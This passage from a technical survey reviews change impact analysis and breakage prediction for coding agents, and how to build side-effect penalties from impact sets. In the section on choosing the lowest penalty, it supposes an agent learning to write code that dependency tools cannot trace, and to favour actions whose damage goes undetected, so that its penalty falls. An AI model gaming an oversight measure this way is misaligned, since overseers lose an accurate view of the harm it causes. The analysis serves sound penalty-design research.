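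The researchers compared RIPPLE with simpler techniques on 100 commits from ALEXANDRIA.

| Technique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change history | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Code dependences | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| Word matching | 11.9% | 25.2% | 13.1% |
| ATHENA | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |

The comparison puts change history at a disadvantage because that version predicted every method edited in up to 100 relevant past commits, with no minimum support or confidence. Some of those commits were very large. For example, three files that developers edited to fix one bug had changed together eight times before, but one of those eight commits touched 282 files. In 21 percent of the test commits, change history still found methods that code dependences missed.

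The comparison probably favors code dependences. ALEXANDRIA does not record where each change began, so Yadavally and Nguyen chose as the starting point the edited method with the most dependences on the other edited methods.

In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) avoided this problem by labeling the edits in 263 commits by hand. Their tool, katIA, uses static analysis to list the code directly connected to the triggering edits. It then gives the list, the edits and the bug report to a language model, which removes or adds items. In another version, one agent gathers evidence, a second revises the list and a third puts it in the required format.

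| Technique, scored on exact names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| With GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| With Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| With three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

A single call to a model mainly helped by removing false alarms. The three agents also found more of the correct answers, but the study can't show whether the division of labor or just the extra calls caused this. Scoring only class and item names, without parameters, raised the agents' F1 to 33.3 percent, so strict matching explains only a small part of the errors.

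The researchers also ran every test three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a single prompt gave the same list all three times for 262 of the 263 commits. Qwen3 Coder Plus did so for 110, and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57. If a penalty depended on one of the less consistent models, an agent could receive different penalties for the same action.

All three are relatively cheap models, and none could read the rest of the project's code. Neither RIPPLE nor katIA tests a coding agent that can search the repository, compile the changed program and read the errors. Such an agent would probably do better, but these results can't show by how much.

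Language models have done much better on written requirements. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o found 85.7 percent of the affected requirements, and engineers would have had to inspect only 3 percent of all requirements to check its answers.

### Predicting edits instead of breakage

All of these code studies score predictions against what developers edited, not against what would break. A model's precision score therefore falls when it correctly predicts a failure that the developer overlooked.

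Even people who can see all the edits disagree about which ones are consequences. In the katIA study, three researchers independently labeled the same 100 commits. On average, two researchers agreed on only 51 percent of the edits that at least one of them had labeled as consequences. They settled their disagreements by majority vote and discussion, but part of the gap between a model's answers and the final labels may reflect reasonable differences of opinion.

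Stengg and colleagues also excluded 117 of 400 commits because they did not contain both a triggering edit and a consequence. Their results, like those of Musco and colleagues, therefore don't cover false alarms on harmless changes.

A list of likely edits would still help an agent finish its work. If the list leads the agent to update A and B along with the column, neither will break. The list is less suitable for an impact penalty, because developers mostly edit what they expect a change to affect, and the side effects that most need predicting are often the ones nobody expected. A model trained on developers' edits may fail to predict the effects that the developers missed. Researchers could avoid this by making changes, recording what breaks, and training a model on the results.

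## Predicting what a coding agent's change will break

In a repository with good tests, an agent can see much of what a change broke by running the tests before and after it. By this measure, coding agents often break things. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started from the code left by the previous one. Depending on the model, the agents broke at least one passing test in 23 to 43 percent of their attempts at a chain. A language model assigned causes to the failed requests, and for all models but one, the most common cause was that the agent broke behavior the request did not touch. The agents relied on tests they had written themselves, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

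### Choosing which tests to run

A regression is a failure in something that used to work. Running a large project's whole test suite after every edit takes too long, so regression test selection picks out only the tests that a change could affect.

One common method records which functions each test runs. For the nightly report program, an invented record might look like this:

| Test | Functions it ran last time |
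|---|---|
| test_labels | clean_region |
| test_totals | totals_by_region, load_sales, clean_region |
| test_email | send_report |

If the agent edits clean_region, the tool selects test_labels and test_totals. This is impact analysis in which the parts of the system are tests, but the agent then runs the selected tests, so selecting a test that the edit doesn't affect wastes only a little computing time.

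Test selection also mostly avoids the problem dynamic analysis has with code that runs only after the change. A test that never reaches the changed code should give the same result as before, as long as nothing else differs. The tool selects every test that does reach it, whatever the program does next. It can still miss effects that involve something the record leaves out, such as a settings file, and it can't reveal changes in behavior that no test checks.

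*PerfAgent* (2026), a system in which an agent repeatedly tries to make a program faster, selects tests this way after each round. It ran 66 to 99 percent fewer tests than the full suite on one benchmark and 47 to 98 percent fewer on another. The final code changes were also correct more often than when the agent chose its own tests.

### TDAD's map from code to tests

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a test selection tool specifically for coding agents. Test-Driven Agentic Development, or TDAD, builds a static graph of a Python project's files, functions, classes and tests. It links tests to code mainly by name, so that test_foo.py goes with foo.py. It then scores each test that has some connection to a changed file:

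score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

| How the test is connected to the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

The scores rank the tests by priority. They are not probabilities of failure, and the researchers initially chose the numbers by judgment. The agent receives a text file listing the related tests for each source file, with short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

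The researchers tried TDAD on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Each task includes tests that passed before the fix and should still pass afterward. The agent used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, in a compressed form that runs on consumer hardware.

| Result | No help | Told to write tests first | Told to write tests first, with the test map |
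|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The share of broken tests fell by 70 percent, but the share of patches that broke something rose slightly, from 30 percent (26 of 86) without help to 34 percent (25 of 74) with the map. The agent also submitted 26 empty patches instead of 14, and an empty patch can't break anything. Alonso and colleagues interpret the empty patches as caution when the map showed a risk. However, the agent submitted 25 empty patches when it had the test-first instructions and no map, so the map may have had little effect on the number.

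Nearly all of the improvement in broken tests came from two tasks, both from the astronomy library astropy:

| Task | Tests broken without help | Tests broken with the map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 | 322 | 12 | 310 |
| astropy-8872 | 80 | none (empty patch) | 80 |
| The other 98 tasks | 160 | 143 | 17 |
| All 100 tasks | 562 | 155 | 407 |

These two tasks account for 390 of the net drop of 407. Without them, the share of broken tests is practically the same, at 1.81 percent with no help and 1.74 percent with the map. A patch that fails all 322 of a task's tests has probably broken something basic, such as an import, and running almost any of those tests would reveal it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to make agents run existing tests before they finish, but very little evidence that TDAD picks the right tests.

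The apparent harm from the test-first instructions is just as concentrated. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 broken tests. The unaided agent had submitted empty patches for two of those tasks. The researchers did not test any of these differences for statistical significance. In a second experiment, with 25 tasks and another small model, the agent resolved eight issues with TDAD and six without it, and broke no tests either way.

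It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to current agents. The agent in the main experiment resolved about 31 percent of its tasks, while Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent as of September 2026. The benchmark also has faults, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing it. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had trained on some of the benchmark's problems and solutions. Bad tests probably distort the count of resolved issues more than the count of regressions, but a model that has memorized the developers' fix is also less likely to break anything.

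A patch can pass the tests and still be harmful. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review patches that had passed. According to Alonso and colleagues, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the 296 patches, and regressions were among the main reasons.

The general idea behind TDAD, that agents benefit from specific information about failures, has better evidence. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and let them try a repair, two of the models fixed about 30 percent of their mistakes in one round. One round that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. In the full chains, giving the bare message after each failure raised the completion rate by 1 to 22 percentage points. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test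 also rose, by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because the agent was repairing code without knowing what was wrong.

### How much static structure agents need

Coding agents usually navigate a repository by searching its text and opening files. A graph could reduce that work and might also help them identify what depends on the code they are changing.

In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code one of five maps of each repository. The first showed where each piece of code was defined, the second which functions called which, and the third which files imported which. The fourth was a searchable index of the documentation, and the fifth combined the other four. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and could query the map at any time.

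| Task | Success without a map | Success with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Name the faulty file in its top ten guesses | 71.7% | 75.7–82.9% |
| Repair or extend a program | 49.0% | 44.3–50.6% |
| Fix a security flaw | 28.9% | 25.3–34.3% |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 44.7% | 37.9–47.8% |

The maps clearly helped the agent find code. They also reduced the amount of text it processed, by 25 to 39 percent on the first task and 17 to 26 percent on the second. But they made little difference to repairs. In 124 cases, an agent with a map failed at a repair that it had managed without one. In 100 of those cases, it found the right files but wrote the wrong change.

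A repair counted as a success only if the existing tests still passed, so a large reduction in breakage should have raised the figures in the second row. Stronger models may make better use of a map. The repair tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

The best choice also depends on the question. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) found that an agent using a graph needed about a tenth as much text to answer questions about callers and chains of dependencies, while an agent that read the files did better on questions that required the full source code. Predicting breakage probably requires both the graph and the source code, since the graph can show which code uses a function but not whether that code will still work after the change.

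In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added comments to the source files above each function, listing what it called and what used it. With these comments, an agent running GPT-5.1-codex included all the relevant functions in its top five guesses on 85.4 percent of tasks, up from 83.2 percent without them. The variation between repeated runs fell by roughly half, but the agent had about 10 percent more text to read. Adding details about data and configuration did not improve accuracy on the same benchmark, although it helped with a few bugs involving indirect dependencies.

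The agent may also ignore structural information that it has to request. In a pilot with 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues gave the agent an optional call-graph tool, but it mostly kept searching the text. The results of an impact analysis should therefore probably appear in output the agent already reads, or the surrounding software should run the analysis automatically.

### Beyond one repository

Agents have more trouble when a task spans several repositories. In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real features and bug fixes that each required changes in at least two repositories. The best of seven agent setups, which used GPT-5.6-sol, completed 42.5 percent of them. In 38 percent of its failures, it did not recognize that one of the repositories needed a change. In one task, Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby software development kits all needed the same feature, but the agent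 updated only the Go version.

These agents could open every repository involved, but the agent that renames the database column has never seen the repository that contains program C. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues mostly measured unfinished work rather than breakage. With the best setup, all existing tests still passed in 91 percent of the repositories.

Following every dependency across repositories would produce many false alarms. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that a library's breaking changes could in theory affect a large share of the programs that use it, but only about a tenth as many actually break. Most of the others don't use the changed part or never upgrade to the new version. When programs do break, the cause is usually a library they depend on only indirectly, so checking only direct dependencies would miss most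 of the breakage.

Su and colleagues address both problems with what they call a Software World Model. It predicts a change's blast set (the components that break). In symbols, let x(v) record whether component v is working or broken before the change, and x′(v) whether it is working or broken afterward. For a system in state s and a change a,

blast set(s, a) = {v : x′(v) ≠ x(v)}

They compare the model with typed dependency reachability, which uses an extracted graph G of services, libraries, databases and their interfaces:

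R(G, a) = {u : u has a dependency path to something that a changes}

The graph is typed, meaning that each edge records a kind of dependency, such as calling a service or reading a column. The reachability search follows only the kinds of edges that can spread breakage. For example, it ignores an edge that records which repository contains a service.

For the column rename, reachability returns services A and D, but the services that break (the blast set) are A, B and C. D still works after the rename. Reachability misses B and C because they depend on the column through hidden channels, which are real dependencies missing from the extracted graph.

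### Why the graph and the change are not enough

Suppose 100 companies have systems that produce identical graphs, and an agent at each company plans the same rename. At 30 of them, service D turns out to use the old column name in code that the graph does not describe, so D breaks. At the other 70, it doesn't. Any predictor that sees only the graph and the change has to give all 100 agents the same answer. These are the expected squared errors for three possible answers:

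| Predicted probability that D breaks | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 0² + 0.7 × 1² | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² | 0.21 |

No answer does better than 0.21, which is the variance of an event with a probability of 0.3. Su and colleagues state the general result for a whole system. Let 1_B be a list with a 1 for each component that breaks and a 0 for each that doesn't, and let f(G, a) be any prediction based only on the graph and the change. Then

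E[‖1_B − f(G, a)‖²] ≥ E[Var(1_B | G, a)]

The left side is the expected squared error, summed over all components. The right side is the variation in what breaks among systems with the same graph and the same change. Neither a larger model nor more training can reduce the error below this amount.

The variation comes from hidden channels and from differences in how well components tolerate a change. A learned model can approach the floor by predicting accurate probabilities, but reachability stays well above it whenever the outcome is uncertain, because it can only output 0 or 1. To get below the floor, a predictor needs information from outside the graph, such as the results of earlier checks. The dependent service's source code could also help, so the limit does not apply to an agent that can read D's repository.

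### Exploring, learning and acting

Su and colleagues start by experimenting on systems they can reset. A program called the explorer takes a saved state of a system and proposes several changes. For example, it might propose renaming the column outright, or adding the new name and keeping the old one. The researchers run every proposal from the same saved state and record what breaks, so any difference in damage must come from the changes themselves. An ordinary record of an agent's work doesn't allow this comparison, because it contains only one change from each state.

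Running changes is resource-intensive, so the explorer selects those likely to be informative. It scores each candidate by multiplying three numbers: how much several trained models disagree about the outcome, how far their predictions depart from reachability, and how unfamiliar the change is. With 100 recorded changes, a model trained on this selection reached an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for a random selection. When training used 360 recorded changes, random selection did slightly better.

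In the learning stage, the researchers fine-tune a small language model on these records. The model takes a description of the change, up to 30 nearby dependencies, and any known failures, and lists the components it predicts will break. It first learns the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it mainly for the F1 score between its list and the observed blast set.

In the acting stage, the agent gets many predictions from the model about the same change, for example 64. If service B appears in 16 of them, its estimated break probability is 16/64, or 0.25. The agent can use these probabilities to choose among versions of a change and to decide which services to check first and which to migrate (update in advance so that they keep working).

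### How well the model predicted breakage

Most of the tests used synthetic systems with four to seven services. Su and colleagues measured ranking regret, the number of extra services that break because the agent did not choose the safest available change. They also gave each migration plan a return, which starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for each service left broken and 0.05 for each action. The rows below come from separate tests, which did not all use the same version of the model.

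| Measure | Reachability | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| F1, synthetic systems | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| F1, hidden channels in synthetic systems | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| F1, hidden channels in real libraries | 0.137 | 0.198 |
| Ranking regret (lower is better) | 1.430 | 0.593 |
| Return of migration plans | 0.685 | 0.757 |

The learned model did better overall and on hidden channels, while reachability did better when damage spread along recorded dependencies, so an agent could reasonably use both. Across nine trained versions of the model, 85 percent of the breaks it missed and 96 percent of its false alarms were in parts of the system that the graph did not connect to the change. The model had therefore learned to predict breaks through hidden channels, but often in the wrong places.

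The synthetic results depend partly on how many dependencies Su and colleagues chose to delete. They built each system with its true dependencies, then removed some from the graph given to the model: 60 percent of the edges for reading or writing columns, 35 percent of those for calls between services and 30 percent of those for event subscriptions. They chose these rates to reflect real extraction failures, but in studies of real call graphs, the gaps vary widely with the language and the tool. Reachability would have done better with fewer missing edges.

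They also left a clue for every deleted edge, such as a record that one service depends in some way on the other's repository. Program C leaves no such clue in anything the agent can see.

A much simpler method, logistic regression, had the highest F1 in that comparison on the synthetic systems. Su and colleagues trained it to compute a probability from a few features, such as the type of change and the number of steps between a service and the changed part. The paper also reports a regret of 0.165 and a return of 0.794 for its supervised controls, both better than the language model's results. The synthetic systems follow fixed rules about which types of change break which types of dependency, and a simple formula may be enough to capture them. The logistic regression's results suggest that much of the gain over reachability comes from training on recorded breakage, whether or not the model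 is a language model.

The experiments on real libraries are more convincing because neither the dependencies nor the tests were artificial. The researchers changed a library in a way that passed the library's own tests, then ran the tests of the packages that depend on it. They evaluated predictions for 984 such changes, including 137 that broke something the graph had missed.

Overall F1 was not very informative, since even a predictor that always answered "nothing breaks" scored fairly well. On the hidden channels, the model's F1 was only 0.142 when given the change and its surroundings, barely above reachability's 0.137. Adding information about how each package used the changed code raised the model's F1 to 0.198. This fits the argument about the error floor, since that information comes from outside the graph. But 0.198 is still low, and an agent relying on the model would miss many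 of these breaks or get many false alarms.

Su and colleagues then tested whether the training improved an agent's own decisions. They trained a somewhat larger, three-billion-parameter model on the recorded breakage and used it directly as the agent. It had to list the services or packages at risk from a given change and choose which to migrate.

| Result | Synthetic systems: untrained, trained | Real libraries: untrained, trained |
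|---|---|---|
| Share of affected components the agent listed | 44%, 59% | 28%, 50% |
| Components left broken per task | 0.60, 0.36 | 0.39, 0.31 |
| Return | 0.721, 0.773 | 0.453, 0.613 |

The trained agent did better on every measure, although it still missed half of the affected packages in the real libraries. Part of the improvement may come from practice with the task, and the researchers note that they would need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to separate this from learning about consequences. They did train two other agents to predict their own observations, such as tool output. Those agents also improved, but less, with returns of 0.548 and 0.571 on the real libraries.

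*Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* tested how well coding models predict test results, memory use and running time for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Even frontier models had modest results, which is a reason to doubt that larger models will predict breakage better without special training.

F1 was also a poor guide to how useful a prediction was. Su and colleagues made a predictor by adding errors to the true blast sets until its F1 fell to 0.213, about half that of reachability. Its ranking regret was still slightly lower than reachability's, at 1.343 compared with 1.430. Reachability often marks the same services for two different changes, so it can't be used to tell which is safer. Across the predictors they compared, regret correlated much more closely with how often a predictor ordered two changes correctly than with F1.

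### When to migrate and when to check

Once the agent has a break probability for a service, it can leave the service alone, migrate it, or check whether it would break and migrate it only if necessary. Let p be the break probability. The expected costs are

leave alone = p × damage

migrate = migration cost

check first = checking cost + p × migration cost

Suppose the probability is 0.3, a migration costs 0.05, a broken service costs 0.25, and a check costs 0.02.

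| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Migrate it | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Check first | 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.035 |

Checking is the best choice. With these values, checking is worthwhile for any break probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The agent should leave the service alone if the probability is lower, and migrate it without checking if the probability is higher. If checks were unavailable, the agent should migrate any service with a break probability above 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

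A graph that only marks services as affected or unaffected can't support this kind of decision. The agent treats the probability that a service is affected as 1 and migrates if the service is reachable, and otherwise treats it as 0 and does nothing. It therefore never has a reason to run a check, even though the graph is often wrong.

The rule simplifies by assuming that a check always gives the right answer, that a migration always works, and that the harm from a broken service doesn't depend on what else has broken. It also relies on accurate probabilities.

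Su and colleagues tested several strategies on 40 migration tasks:

| Strategy | Return when a check costs 0.01 | Return when a check costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Migrate according to reachability, no checks | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Migrate according to the learned model, no checks | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Use the learned model and check where unsure | 0.764 | 0.760 |
| Check every service that might be affected | 0.826 | 0.780 |

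Checking everything scored higher than the learned model at both check penalties. The penalty totals imply that the agent made about 4.6 checks per task, so checking everything would have scored about 0.872 with no penalty for checks. It would fall below the learned model's 0.757 only if the penalty per check exceeded about 0.025, half the penalty for a migration.

However, these systems were very small. If a change could affect 200 services, checking all of them at 0.02 each would cost as much as leaving 16 of them broken. Su and colleagues intend their model for cases like this, where checking everything would cost more than the damage the predictions could prevent.

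Predictions can also help an agent decide when to run a canary, a trial run of the whole system that reveals the complete blast set. In the experiment, always running a canary gave a return of 0.823, at an average cost of 0.050 per task. Running one only when the model's predictions justified it gave the same return and reduced the cost to 0.010. For an agent that can safely test its changes, this may be the most practical use of a rough prediction.

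## Turning an impact set into a penalty

A designer who wants to penalize an agent for the effects in an impact set has to turn the set into an amount. The simplest way is to count its members:

penalty = λ × |EIS|

Here EIS is the estimated impact set and λ is the penalty's weight. A static analysis tool can often compute the penalty before the agent acts, so the agent doesn't have to break anything to learn it. A change that affects a hundred programs would also get a larger penalty than one that affects a single program. However, the size of the estimated set can be nearly right even if most of its members are wrong.

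### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a change actually affects 20 parts of a system, and the tool has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.5, roughly what Cai and Santelices measured for developers' changes.

correct predictions = 0.5 × 20 = 10

size of the list = 10 / 0.4 = 25

The tool missed 10 of the 20 real effects and listed 15 that will never happen. These errors partly cancel in the count, so the agent is penalized for 25 effects instead of 20. The ratio of the estimated count to the true count is always recall divided by precision, here 1.25. A tool with 10 percent precision and 10 percent recall would therefore get the count exactly right.

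If this ratio were the same for every change, the designer could correct for it by adjusting λ. But precision and recall vary a lot between changes, and the designer doesn't know either for the change the agent is considering.

An early industrial trial may have had this problem. *A Lightweight Approach to Technical Risk Estimation via Probabilistic Impact Analysis* (Walker, Holmes and colleagues, 2006) describes a tool that uses a project's dependencies and change history to estimate which files a planned change will touch. A team of four at a software company made their own guesses for nine tasks, then tried the tool on them.

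| Task | Files changed | Tool's estimate | Team's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First optimization | 10 | 10–17 | 5–10 |
| Second optimization | 5 | 2–13 | 2–4 |
| Third optimization | 4 | 1 | 3–5 |
| First bug fix | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Second bug fix | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Third bug fix | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| First new requirement | 2 | 11–31 | 1–2 |
| Second new requirement | 3 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Third new requirement | 2 | 5–9 | 1–2 |

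The tool's estimate included the true number for three tasks, and the team's guess did for six. The tool got two of the three optimizations right, yet the team found it least useful for optimizations. Walker and colleagues suspect that the counts matched by coincidence and that the tool had flagged the wrong files, but they couldn't check because they had only the counts.

Counting also treats every part as equally important. A designer could instead give the payroll program, one of the 20 affected parts, a weight of 100 and every other part a weight of 1.

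| Total | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 100 + 19 | 119 |
| Estimate if the tool misses payroll | 25 | 25 |
| Estimate if the tool finds payroll | 100 + 24 | 124 |

The penalty is now either about right or far too low, depending on whether the tool finds payroll. If payroll is as easy to find as the other parts, the two outcomes are equally likely. The designer can't tell from the tool's average recall which one has occurred.

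### Choosing the lowest penalty

An agent under a penalty compares several actions and tends to choose one with a low penalty. Suppose it has two ways to complete a task:

| Action | Breaks through recorded dependencies | Breaks through hidden channels | Estimated count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If both actions earn the same task reward, the agent chooses the second, which does more damage. A higher λ only strengthens this preference. Without any penalty, the agent would be indifferent, so here the penalty makes the outcome worse.

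The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose an agent has ten ways to complete a task, each of which breaks four parts, and the tool has an even chance of finding each break. The estimates average 2 breaks, but the lowest of the ten averages only about 0.5 and is 0 in 48 percent of cases. The agent will usually choose an action whose damage the tool has mostly missed, so the tool's accuracy on ordinary changes overstates its accuracy on the changes the agent makes.

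Training could make this worse. An agent that receives more reward when the tool finds fewer effects may learn to write code that the tool can't follow. For example, it might build database queries from short strings, as service B does, because later changes to the database would then appear to affect fewer programs. It could learn this habit without any representation of the tool, because such code led to higher rewards. Rafieian and colleagues used a coding agent for the opposite purpose, to rewrite programs so that static tools could follow them.

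### Comparison with the yardstick

A count of the impact set partly meets three of the five requirements for an estimate of side effects and does not meet the other two.

| Requirement | What a list from a dependency graph provides |
|---|---|
| Comparative | Partly. It lists effects that could come from the change, but can't show which failures would have happened anyway. |
| Graded | Partly. More affected parts cost more, but a slow program costs as much as a broken one. |
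| Weighted by importance | No. |
| Extends over time | Partly. It can include a program that won't run until tonight, but it ignores planned repairs. |
| Separates intended effects | No. |

The list does have one advantage over a one-step comparison of states. If the graph contains program C's dependence on the renamed column, the tool lists C immediately, without simulating the hours until the nightly report.

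A more serious problem is that the penalty can be larger for an agent that repairs what its change would break. In the column example, the tool listed services A and D, so the penalty counts two effects for a careless agent, which breaks A, B and C. A careful agent finds B and C itself and updates all three services along with the column. Under Arnold and Bohner's convention, the estimated set includes the parts where a change starts, so B and C are now in it. The careful agent breaks none of the services, but its penalty counts all four.

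Leaving out the parts the agent edits would not solve this. The careful agent would then be penalized only for D, but a careless agent could shorten its list by editing a comment in each affected program. The designer needs to know whether a program still works after the whole change, and a dependency path can't show that, because service A depends on the column both before and after a successful update.

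### Dependency reachability and state reachability

Impact analysis follows links between parts of a system, whereas relative reachability depends on which states of the world the agent can still reach. Two invented changes show how far apart the results can be:

| Change | Functions that depend on the changed part | Can the agent restore the old state? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared function that formats dates | 300 | Yes, by restoring one line |
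| Delete an old column that no program reads, with no backup | 0 | No |

If the agent restores the date function before anyone runs the program, the edit has no lasting effect. The deletion permanently removes every future in which the company still has the data. Relative reachability, without discounting, would therefore penalize the deletion more than the edit. The count gives the deletion no penalty, and no choice of λ can make it penalize the deletion more than the edit.

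A list of current users is incomplete. An auditor might need the deleted column's data next year, but no program reads it today, so the tool has no dependency to follow.

A designer could use other sources to find out which changes the agent can undo, and lower the penalty for those. Version control shows whether the agent can restore the old code, and backup records show whether it can restore the data. However, restoring the code doesn't undo what the program did in the meantime. If the changed date function ran for a week, the program may have printed the wrong due date on thousands of invoices.

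### Adding probabilities and weights

A better penalty would replace the count with an estimate of expected harm:

expected harm = Σ p(v) × w(v)

The sum runs over all parts v of the system, p(v) is the probability that the action breaks v, and w(v) is the harm if it does. If payroll has a weight of 100 and a break probability of 0.5, it adds 50 to the penalty, whereas a yes-or-no prediction would add either 0 or 100. The failures don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. But the formula does assume that the harm from several failures equals the sum of their separate harms, which isn't true of a database and its backup, since losing both is much worse than the sum of losing each alone.

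Walker and colleagues' tool uses the same formula, with w(v) as the cost of changing a file. It estimates a probability for each dependency from how often the two files changed together, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and uses the highest product. It also gives a range for each estimate, which is narrower when there is more history. If two files changed together in 1 of 10 revisions, the range is about 0.05 to 0.16. For 100 of 1,000 revisions it is 0.099 to 0.101, and for files with no history it is 0 to 1.

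The researchers set every cost to 1, which they call "clearly unrealistic", so the tool's calculation is structured like a risk estimate but doesn't account for importance. The industrial team simplified the results further by counting only files with at least a 50 percent chance of changing. This can discard most of the expected impact. If twenty files each have a 40 percent chance of changing, the expected number of changes is eight, but the team would have counted none.

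Better probabilities require information that a dependency graph usually lacks. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, a set of case studies in an aerospace and an automotive company, found that changes tend to spread when there is too little margin between connected components. *Change propagation analysis for systems with design margins* adds these margins to a model of how changes spread. In its hairdryer example, the most central component was not necessarily the best place for extra margin. In software, the margin might be the spare time before a timeout. If a program waits five seconds for a reply, slowing the reply from one second to two would do no harm, but slowing it from four to six would cause a failure, even though both changes follow the same edge in the graph.

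The probabilities would also have to allow for effects the tool doesn't detect. If the tool usually misses half of them, an empty list should still carry some penalty. A designer could estimate this penalty from past changes, but the estimate might be too low for changes that an agent selected because their lists were short.

People have to supply the weights, and they can't simply copy them from estimates of how much work a change will cause. *Prioritising engineering change propagation risk estimates* found that the diesel engine components with the greatest risk of significant redesign did not always deserve the highest priority. A company could probably agree on rough weights for a few hundred services, but a single weight is imprecise for a service that both takes payments and displays a holiday banner.

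Intended effects are hard to subtract when the task covers only some of the effects on a component. If someone asks the agent to retire service A, the designer could remove A from the impact set before calculating the penalty. But the penalty would then miss the loss of any invoices that only A stores, which the person probably wants to keep. The agent also can't be allowed to decide which effects are intended, because it could lower its penalty by declaring that all of them are. A person, or a separate model that sees only the request, could list the intended effects before the agent starts planning.

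### Likelihood times impact

Engineers who design physical products have a more developed way to combine these quantities, called the Change Prediction Method. It came from a study at Westland Helicopters, which partly redesigned its EH101 helicopter for each new customer. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001) reported the study and an early version of the method, and Clarkson and colleagues published the standard version in 2004. *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design* (Brahma and Wynn, 2023) reviews 143 publications and describes the method as the first and most established of its type.

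Experts first divide the product into components and identify the direct links between them. They then give each link two numbers between 0 and 1, a likelihood and an impact. Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *How to build a change model* defines the likelihood as the average probability that a change to one component will require a change to the other. It defines the impact as the average share of the second component's design work that engineers would then have to redo.

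Changes can also spread indirectly, so the method combines the paths between two components. In simplified form,

path likelihood = product of the likelihoods of its links

combined likelihood = 1 − Π (1 − path likelihood)

risk = combined likelihood × combined impact

The symbol Π denotes the product of the terms for all the paths. Suppose a change to component X has a 0.2 likelihood of directly requiring a change to Z. It also has a 0.6 likelihood of requiring a change to Y, and a change to Y has a 0.5 likelihood of requiring a change to Z.

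direct path = 0.2

path through Y = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

combined likelihood = 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44

If the combined impact on Z is 0.5, the risk is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. *Evaluating the Risk of Change Propagation* (Oduncuoglu and Thomson, 2011) applies the method to a thermos flask. A change to the stopper has a combined likelihood of 0.60 of spreading to the lid and a combined impact of 0.90 on it, so the risk is 0.54.

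The formula treats the paths as independent, so it overstates the likelihood if they share a link. If two paths share a first link with likelihood 0.5, and every later link is certain, the true likelihood is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75. Walker and colleagues' rule of using only the strongest path would correctly give 0.5. But for component Z, whose paths are independent, the rule would give 0.3, which is lower than the combined likelihood of 0.44.

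Some evidence suggests that the method works. Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in *Heuristics for Change Prediction*, report that its predictions for a diesel engine with 41 components "clearly matched the expectations of experienced designers and historic change data". The agreement with designers is weak evidence, since experienced designers also supplied the method's inputs. The agreement with past changes is more convincing, but the paper gives no precision or recall, so we can't compare the method with the software techniques.

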